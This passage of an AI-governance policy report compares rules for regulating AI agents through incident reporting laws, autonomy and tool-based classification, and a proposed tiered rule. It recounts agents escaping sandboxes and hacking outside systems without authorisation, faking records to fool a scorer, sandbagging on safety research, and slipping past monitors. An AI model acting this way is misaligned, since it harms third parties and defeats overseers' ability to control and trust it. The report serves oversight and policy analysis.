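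They also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less. When Mythos 5 did not try, it usually cited practical obstacles, so its rate might be higher where an attack is easier.

The low rates for newer Claude models are hard to interpret because those models were much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test. This evaluation awareness also complicates capability tests. Astra instead wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

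### What each trigger would have shown beforehand

A capability trigger would probably have flagged the models in both incidents. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos 5 because of its hacking skills, and OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the government had asked OpenAI to release in stages. But OpenAI was running the test partly to find out what its models could do. A rule that applied only once the test was scored would have taken effect after the damage, so a capability trigger for such models has to apply to the test itself.

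Testing one agent at a time would also have underestimated what the group could do. According to METR, the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents ran experiments that might help the others, even though this risked failing their own tasks.

Capability is also a poor guide to how a model will behave. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of the simulated challenges and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%, although the successor is presumably at least as capable. A capability score would not have shown this gap, some of which may be due to evaluation awareness.

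An intended-use trigger would not have flagged either case. OpenAI and AISI both wanted to measure dangerous abilities so that people could guard against them. AISI would pass any check on its staff and their intentions, and OpenAI had no plans to sell the research model. If anything, the good purpose increased the danger, because it was the reason for removing the safeguards.

Observed behaviour gave the best warning at OpenAI. A rule requiring a company to stop when an agent got unauthorised internet access would have made OpenAI stop in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI later found in its records that, during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly probed the limits of their tools and looked for hidden files. Training had rewarded some of that behaviour.

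Anthropic had a similar warning in its files but had not read it. Its separate assessment of four other incidents describes a test in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model went on to get into a security company's database. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. This was one of Anthropic's usual pre-release tests, so it presumably took place before the model came out on June 9. Anthropic found the incident only when it searched its transcripts, and disclosed it on July 30, two days after AISI stopped its own runs.

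A tester who relied on interviews would have reached the wrong conclusion, since Mythos 5 could call an attack harmful and then carry it out. A simulated challenge like those AISI built later might have caught the problem before release. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

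### What developers have to report

Three laws now require some AI companies to report incidents, though one has yet to take effect.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national authority where the incident happened | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Depends on high-risk rules that the EU has postponed to December 2027 or later |
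| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025; the Commission has had power to enforce it since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Applies since January 2026 |
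| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Applies from January 1, 2027 |

Under SB 53, a developer that sees an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Europe's code of practice for the most capable models makes the vague deadline in Article 55 more specific. Companies that sign the code promise a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

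The European rules define a serious incident by its results. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's list of "critical safety incidents" is narrower:

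- someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

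Only the fourth can apply before any harm has happened. New York's definition closely follows California's.

The laws differ on tests and internal use. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on sale, but developers must report serious incidents when they test high-risk systems in real-world conditions. According to its preamble, a model used purely for internal processes doesn't count as on the market if those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. California's law covers internal use. Developers must state in their reports whether an incident involved internal use, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks that internal use could pose. California's fourth category of incident excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

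### Would anyone have had to report these incidents?

Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, so for California only the fourth category could apply. The agents did try to deceive, looking for ways to falsify their own records, and METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests of deception might not have protected the company. But in the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned about fooling an automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, and could also dispute whether the research model had used enough computation to be a frontier model. Pho's report that SB 53 did not cover the attack is consistent with either argument.

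European rules might treat the models in the same attack differently. GPT-5.6 Sol was due for public release on July 9, during the incident, so Article 55 could apply to it if OpenAI offered it in Europe. The research model, which caused most of the damage, was for internal use only. OpenAI could claim the exemption for internal processes, but a break-in at another company is hard to describe as internal.

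Mythos 5's conduct at AISI fits California's list even less well. The model deceived a software maintainer, but the fourth category covers only deception of the developer. As a British public body, AISI has no duties under any of these laws, but it published its findings on August 4, a week after discovering the incident.

A strict deadline wouldn't have helped at OpenAI, because the company disclosed its part in the break-in one day after discovering it, within even a 72-hour limit. The period starts when the company learns of the incident, as it does for automated vehicle crash reports, and OpenAI took too long to learn of it. A duty like the one in the 2026 biology policy, to halt and report within 24 hours when research may have become dangerous, could have applied in May. None of the AI laws has an equivalent for an agent that escapes its sandbox without hurting anyone.

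The reporting rules wouldn't cover the hypothetical software-repair agent either. Nobody was hurt when it logged in to the manufacturer's systems, and it didn't deceive its provider. The two state laws put duties only on developers, so the hospital wouldn't have to report the login even if it had noticed it immediately.

### How good is the evidence?

Investigators can reconstruct an agent's conduct in more detail than most human wrongdoing, because software often records each action along with the model's written reasoning. METR had about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. But it estimates it had only a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. Many transcripts lacked short sections, and some agents communicated through other channels. The faked entries METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out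 subtler ones.

Three investigators could not read all this in six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave much of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a plainly malicious change to a Hugging Face project without making clear that it was malicious. METR noticed no deliberate lies but wasn't confident it would have caught them.

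OpenAI also set the dates and questions for the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note in the text. Investigators were not allowed to examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, although a regulator would want to know both before letting the company resume. METR has called for independent investigations that cover such questions and acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A report filed within 72 hours or even 15 days is therefore likely to describe what happened but offer little reliable explanation of why.

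When hundreds of agents are involved, it is also hard to attribute a break-in to one of them. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on OpenAI's message board, and other agents passed its instructions on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Some of the 1,200 agents refused to attack anybody. A rule that suspended only the agents that broke in would leave the coordinator running if it had just given orders, and new agents on the same model could take over the work. OpenAI was responsible for all of the agents, much as Cruise was for its whole fleet.

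Monitoring can also miss the behaviour. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests missed a case from January 2026 because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic later ran one kind of new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, on its Mythos 5 incident. The monitor would have let the incident pass because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had quietly done worse work on some safety research and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

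Other monitors did better in checks that the two companies ran after the incidents. Anthropic found that its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both companies knew what they were looking for, so the results are weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform in the next incident, which may look different.

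Even a correct count of incidents doesn't give a general rate. Anthropic eventually searched 481 million transcripts and found only four incidents of that severity, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with one model. In most of Anthropic's transcripts the model had no chance to attack an outsider, whereas AISI gave its model open internet access and a very hard task. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into its systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. That is reassuring about ChatGPT but not about OpenAI's laboratory, where the agents ran without them.

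### Learning from near-misses

Supporters of judging agents by conduct can reply to the usual complaint, that someone has to be harmed first, by pointing out that near-misses provide evidence before a disaster does. In the AISI case, a maintainer prevented the harm by rejecting some code, and the institute still learned enough to start watching its tests as they run and to require a reason for each grant of internet access. Anthropic has added tests modelled on its own incidents. OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot", and one of METR's investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, agreed but thought it "might be the last one we get".

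A near-miss helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI had several between May and early July, and each time it either continued the work or resumed it after repairs. It lacked clear rules on when staff should report a concern and who could stop a test, and has since begun to write them.

The public also learned about most of this because companies chose to disclose it. METR admits it considered that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A legal duty to report would make disclosure less dependent on goodwill. But it would also give a careless company a reason not to monitor its agents, because it can't report incidents it doesn't detect. The duty would therefore have to include monitoring.

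Lawmakers would also have to define a near-miss narrowly. In Anthropic's large search, a first automatic pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, far more than any agency could read. If developers had to report only cases where an agent reached a system nobody had allowed it to use, they would file far fewer reports, and OpenAI would still have had a case to report in May.

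## Proposals for classifying agents, and a combined rule worked through

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for other things, such as viruses, pumps, cars and AI models that only answer questions. Researchers and officials have since proposed ways to classify agents, but they disagree about whether regulators should look at the use, the model, the company, the agent's independence from its user, its tools, or the setting it works in.

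### Uses, models or companies

Supporters of regulating uses want the law to apply only where AI affects people, leaving developers free to experiment. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that this approach can burden far more people than it spares. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025 that would have required businesses to write impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans or healthcare. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

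A supporter could answer that this is bad drafting, and that the EU's exemption for narrow procedural tasks shows how to avoid it. The point about timing is harder to answer. A model can acquire a tendency to deceive during training, before anyone uses it, and its users can rarely detect that tendency. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers, so a rule about customers' uses would not have covered them.

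Supporters of classifying agents by capability want the duties to fall on the few developers of the strongest models, not on users. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a separate legal category for the most advanced systems as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government mostly agree. They have found it harder to agree on a definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a compute threshold raises, such as whether to count failed training runs, the computation used to produce artificial training data, or learning after release. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses while it works, although the same model usually performs better with more of it. A threshold based directly on dangerous properties avoids these problems but gives developers a reason not to look for them in their models.

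The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct the federal AI standards centre to write a definition based on the relevant capabilities and keep it current. This would deal with outdated numbers, and independent testers could look for capabilities that a developer would prefer not to find. But the rule would still classify models, so it would not distinguish between the hospital and the extortionist, who use the same model.

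Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a pill more dangerous after it has left the factory. Agents are more like the bank's products, because providers keep changing the models and safeguards behind them. A company could also report new capabilities at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model.

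A company might split itself up to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be obvious, because few firms are at the frontier and courts already know how to treat related companies as one. But they admit they don't have "any very good answer" for dangerous models from smaller companies. Gardhouse and colleagues see the same problem in the laws in California and New York, which may miss highly capable agents that smaller organisations develop or deploy. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the largest developers would still need their own oversight, whatever rules applied to everyone else. That is a good reason to have such a law, but the law would do little to oversee the software-repair agent if its provider is a 40-person company that rents somebody else's model.

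According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a related proposal for an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to federal court. The Cato Institute attributes the appeal of FINRA, a similar body that oversees American securities brokers, to its ability to keep pace with its industry and draw on the industry's expertise. Critics fear that companies would capture an AI version, or that its rules would stifle them.

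### Grading agents by autonomy

Engineers have long graded machines by how much they do without a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that companies build for themselves, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for controlling undersea equipment. It adopts a newer scale from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which depends on the user's role:

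- Level 1, operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
- Level 2, collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads, and asks for the user's advice and preferences.
- Level 4, approver: the agent asks only when it is stuck or before a consequential action.
- Level 5, observer: the user can only watch the agent or switch it off.

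"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run all day unsupervised. The paper proposes that an outside body test each agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The certificate would apply to one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed.

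Interface proposes using its own five levels of autonomy to decide how much liability shifts from users to developers. This would give developers a reason to build in approval steps and off-switches. Interface would keep some liability with the user at every level, because a user might otherwise deploy a highly autonomous agent carelessly and expect the developer to pay for any damage. It also admits that nobody yet has a good way to measure autonomy.

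The levels are confusing because different scales use the same terms differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which collects rival scales, includes one where the AI is a "consultant" at Level 2, whereas on Feng's scale the user is a consultant at Level 3. A statute could avoid this confusion by choosing one scale.

A more serious problem is that an agent's autonomy is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. An agent that has only a calculator can run unsupervised for a year without hurting anyone. Feng and colleagues point out that a Level 4 agent may be about as risky as a Level 5 one if its user approves whatever it proposes. Approval also works only if the agent recognises which actions are consequential. The hospital's team approves every repair, so a certificate could have correctly placed its agent at Level 4, but the agent logged in to the manufacturer's systems without asking while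 working towards a repair.

### Tools, permissions and settings

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a paper partly from Singapore's government technology agency, grades agents by the actions their tools allow, such as running code, making payments, publishing official statements and changing system settings. It links each action to risks and recommended controls, so an agent that can pay suppliers gets more scrutiny than one that only searches the web.

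The framework gives three reasons for classifying actions instead of individual tools. First, tools overlap in what they do, and a single tool can do many things, so rules for each tool would soon be out of date. Second, an organisation can match its controls to the actions without studying every agent from scratch. Third, people with no technical training can understand why an agent that makes payments is risky.

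But the actions on the list aren't independent. An agent that can write and run code may also be able to query a database or send an email, if its network connection allows. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, similarly notes that agents that operate an ordinary computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them. Many useful agents would therefore be able to take most of the actions on the list. The government agency's framework partly deals with this by also examining access controls and monitoring, and it accepts that significant risk may remain after an organisation applies several controls.

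IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", the range of things it may do, from its autonomy in deciding when and how to do them. It asks whether the agent can reach outside systems, the organisation's own systems or only a sandbox, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The hospital's sealed agent and the extortionist's agent differ greatly on these measures.

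IMDA recommends human approval at important points, such as before an agent deletes a database, because people cannot continuously watch large numbers of agents. It also recommends regular checks that approvers are still paying attention. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a May update added case studies on systems with several agents, agents from outside suppliers and people's tendency to trust automation too much. Because the framework is guidance and each organisation that wants to use an agent assesses its own risk, the framework works best for organisations that are already careful.

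Gardhouse and colleagues want the law itself to take account of an agent's setting. They argue that an agent's risk depends on its environment, tools and permissions, and may have little connection to its intended purpose. They would also use the law that already governs these settings, such as contract, tort and financial regulation. But nobody sees the whole setting. The provider knows the model, the deployer knows what it has connected, and the company that makes a tool may have no role under the EU AI Act. When several deployers' agents interact, no single company can get all the relevant information.

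They suggest that regulators need to keep track of how agents behave, and that a central body such as the EU's AI Office should pool the information it already collects. Regulators would be starting with little public information. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a survey of 67 agents in which fewer than a fifth of the developers had published a formal safety policy and fewer than a tenth mentioned external safety testing. Those figures are from early 2025 and count only what developers disclosed, so actual practice may have been better.

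### US standards work

American officials have worked on several parts of the problem without classifying agents. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that NIST, the federal standards agency, began work in February on agents' security, identity and ability to work together. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how to identify agents and control their access. In November NIST requested comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers how to measure how much more people can do with AI's help.

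The most useful document for classification is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. The agent's login to the manufacturer's systems would probably count, even though nobody was hurt, but the extortionist's attack would not, because he ordered it.

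Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but they are voluntary, so the manufacturer couldn't insist on any of them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work.

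### A combined rule

The following illustrative rule draws on most of these proposals. It covers only agents that could break into computer systems.

**Capability and affordances decide who is covered.** The provider, or an independent tester, runs the agent against a test network with its usual tools and as many copies as customers can run. If the agent gets in, the rule covers it. What a deployer then lets it reach determines the tier:

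| Tier | What the agent can reach | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sealed network with copies of software | Logs and automated monitoring |
| 2 | The deployer's live systems, or outside systems on a fixed list | The same, plus software that blocks everything not on the list |
| 3 | The open internet, or other people's systems without a fixed list | The same monitoring, with limits that fit the job and somebody on duty who can stop the agent |

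A deployer has to reassess the tier before it adds a tool or connection, as with Feng's certificates. Human approval doesn't lower the tier, because the person may approve everything or never hear about the action that matters.

**Declared use sets the conditions**, but a good purpose never lowers the tier. A deployer that wants to test security must have permission from the owner of every target, and the provider must confirm this with each owner. A deployer that wants to repair software must be able to undo a failed repair.

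**Observed behaviour moves an agent up or down between tiers.** After a control incident, the deployer must pause the agent, tell the provider and the regulator within 24 hours, and apply the duties of the next tier up. In Tier 3, the agent stays off until the regulator approves its return. The provider then checks whether other customers' agents have done the same. If the model is at fault, every deployment of it moves up a tier.

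A deployment can move down to the next tier's duties after completing 3,000 similar tasks in the same setting without an incident. By the rule of three, this makes a true incident rate above one in 1,000 unlikely. In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) propose reassessing AI systems after major updates, after a set period such as 12 months, or when users report a change. They also propose procedures and grace periods for moving between tiers. Under the combined rule, a major update would restart the count of 3,000. A grace period would make sense when an agent moves up a tier because of an update, but not after a break-in.

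**A catch-all clause covers unlisted agents.** If a provider knows, or the regulator tells it, that a customer is using any of its agents to attack computer systems, the provider must suspend that use until the regulator approves it. The regulator's notice must identify the customer or the use and expire after 30 days unless renewed. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter on the two Claude models met neither condition.

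### Knowledge when the provider has logs

Under the export rules, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when somebody avoids the facts. An exporter of pumps learns little after the sale, whereas an AI provider may have a record of everything its customers' agents do, even if nobody has read most of it.

The combined rule requires logs and monitoring, and treats what the monitor flags differently from what is only stored. This avoids two problems. If everything in the logs counted as knowledge, a provider would be responsible for millions of transcripts its staff had never seen, and would have a strong reason to stop keeping them. Counting only what staff had read would give the provider a reason not to read them.

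A session that triggers one alert can still be unlikely to be an attack. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is an attack, and that a monitor flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless sessions. In 100,000 sessions, it flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless sessions, so only about 8% of its alerts are correct. If a second monitor with the same error rates checks the flagged sessions and makes independent mistakes, it flags 81 attacks and about 10 harmless sessions, so about 89% of the sessions flagged by both monitors are attacks.

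Under the combined rule, one alert is a red flag that the provider must resolve within a day. A second independent alert, a staff member's finding that the session is probably an attack, or an alert that the provider ignores for more than a day counts as knowledge. A provider that switches off its monitor or deletes its logs has "self-blinded", and the regulator may assume it knew what a working monitor would have flagged. Two monitors often miss the same things, especially if both run on similar models, so the provider would have to show that the monitors' errors were reasonably independent.

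Knowledge also has to be about something specific. If an agent makes an unauthorised login in one task in 1,000, a customer who runs 5,000 tasks has a 99.3% chance of at least one:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

A large provider therefore always knows that some customer's agent will misbehave. If that general awareness counted as knowledge, the catch-all clause would apply to every product on the market. Knowledge should instead mean awareness of a dangerous use by an identifiable customer. For unintended conduct, it should mean awareness of a fault in an identifiable setup, such as agents with access to stored passwords. A provider that knew of such a fault would have to warn everyone with that setup.

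Some providers hold no logs, either because a customer has paid for privacy or because the model is open-weight. A customer who keeps the logs should take over the duties to monitor and to resolve alerts. The provider of an open-weight model would usually know about a use only if somebody told it, and by then it might be unable to stop that use.

### The software-repair agent under the combined rule

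The model can break into a test network, so the rule covers all three versions of the agent.

The hospital's security team, working on copies in a sealed network, is in Tier 1. The rule requires little of this team. It needs logs, automated monitoring and a way to undo repairs, but not anyone else's permission, because the copies are the hospital's own.

The extortionist is in Tier 3 as soon as he connects the agent to the internet. He declares that he is testing the hospital's security, so the provider calls the hospital on a number it found itself. The hospital has never heard of him, so the provider now knows his declaration is false and must refuse him.

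He could instead claim to be repairing his own server and ask for Tier 2, with the hospital's address on his list. The provider should make him prove that he controls the address, for example by placing a file on the server. This check fails if he has already broken into the server. The rule also does little if he downloads an open-weight model and runs it himself, because no provider checks his story or monitors his agent.

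The unplanned login begins with an ordinary change, when the team connects the agent to the live scan server and the manufacturer's website. Before doing this, the team has to move the deployment to Tier 2 and add the server and the website to the fixed list. If the manufacturer's internal systems have a different address from its download page, the software blocks the login.

If they share an address, the list doesn't help, and early detection depends on the monitor, which could flag the use of a password that the hospital never supplied. Once someone confirms the login, the team has to pause the agent, report the incident and move to Tier 3 duties, while the provider looks for similar logins elsewhere. The manufacturer would probably hear within a day. If the monitor misses the login, the manufacturer discovers it two days later, as before.

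The catch-all clause matters when the extortionist uses a weaker agent. Suppose he uses a marketing agent, which cannot break into anything, to send the hospital's staff 5,000 emails with a link to a fake login page. The agent failed the break-in test, so no tier applies. But the police trace the emails and tell the regulator, which informs the provider. The clause then requires the provider to suspend his account, though some staff may already have typed in their passwords.

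### A comparison on 100,000 invented deployments

Nobody knows how many agents cause harm, so every number in this example is invented. Out of 100,000 deployments, 200 belong to malicious users, 800 to honest users whose agents will do something harmful, and 99,000 are harmless. Without oversight, each of the 1,000 harmful deployments does five harmful acts a year.

The single-trigger rules and the combined rule work as follows:

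- **Capability:** the rule flags 95% of harmful deployments and 40% of harmless ones, because many ordinary businesses use powerful models. Flagged deployments must follow strict conditions, which prevent all harm.
- **Intended use:** the rule flags a quarter of the malicious users, since the rest lie convincingly. It flags 5% of everyone else, including the honest users whose agents will go wrong, because their purposes look like anyone else's. The same strict conditions apply.
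- **Observed behaviour:** monitors detect each harmful act with a probability of one half, and the regulator then shuts the deployment down. They also wrongly flag 2% of harmless deployments during the year.
- **Combined:** the capability test covers the same deployments as the capability rule. But only those with wide access, 80% of all harmful deployments and 10% of all harmless ones, face strict conditions from the start. Monitors watch the other covered deployments, with the same error rates as in the observed-behaviour rule. The catch-all clause stops 10 of the 50 uncovered harmful deployments after two acts each.

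Under the observed-behaviour rule, the first harmful act always happens. The second happens only if the monitor missed the first, which has a probability of one half, and so on. The average number of acts per harmful deployment is therefore:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 ≈ 1.94

The monitor misses all five acts in one in 32 harmful deployments. The table gives the results for a year, with harms rounded to the nearest ten.

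| Rule | Harmless deployments caught | Harmful deployments missed | Harms before detection | Harms by missed deployments | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 39,600 | 50 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Intended use | 4,950 | 910 | 0 | 4,550 | 4,550 |
| Observed behaviour | 1,980 | 31 | 1,780 | 160 | 1,940 |
| Combined | 10,494 | 45 | 290 | 220 | 510 |

The intended-use rule restricts more harmless deployments than the observed-behaviour rule and also allows more harms. This follows largely from the assumption that four in five harmful deployments belong to honest users, whose deployments can't be identified as harmful from their purpose. The other three rules trade off preventing harms against leaving harmless deployments unrestricted. The capability rule allows the fewest harms but restricts two in five harmless deployments, while the observed-behaviour rule restricts very few but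 allows nearly eight times as many harms.

To rank the four rules, a regulator has to judge how many needless restrictions are worth accepting to prevent one harm. If that number is 10, the combined rule ranks first, followed by observed behaviour, capability and intended use. Below about 6, observed behaviour ranks first, and above about 112, capability does. The number is probably low for a minor harm, such as an agent ordering the wrong printer paper. For an attack that shuts down a hospital, it is well above 112, so a regulator might reasonably apply strict conditions to every capable agent that can reach a hospital's live systems.

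This ranking assumes that strict conditions always work, but OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. If the conditions instead fail in half of the harmful deployments they apply to, the capability rule allows 2,625 harms and does worse than observed behaviour on both harms and needless restrictions. The combined rule allows about 1,290 harms, because its monitors still catch many of the agents that its conditions fail to stop. If one harm counts as much as ten needless restrictions, observed behaviour now narrowly ranks first. The combined rule overtakes it when one harm counts as much as about 13.

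The comparison leaves out the burden of monitoring. This favours the observed-behaviour rule, which needs logs and monitors for all 100,000 deployments, while the combined rule needs them only for the 40,550 it covers. If monitoring one deployment is a tenth as burdensome as a needless restriction, and one harm counts as much as ten such restrictions, the combined rule ranks first again, even if its conditions fail half the time.
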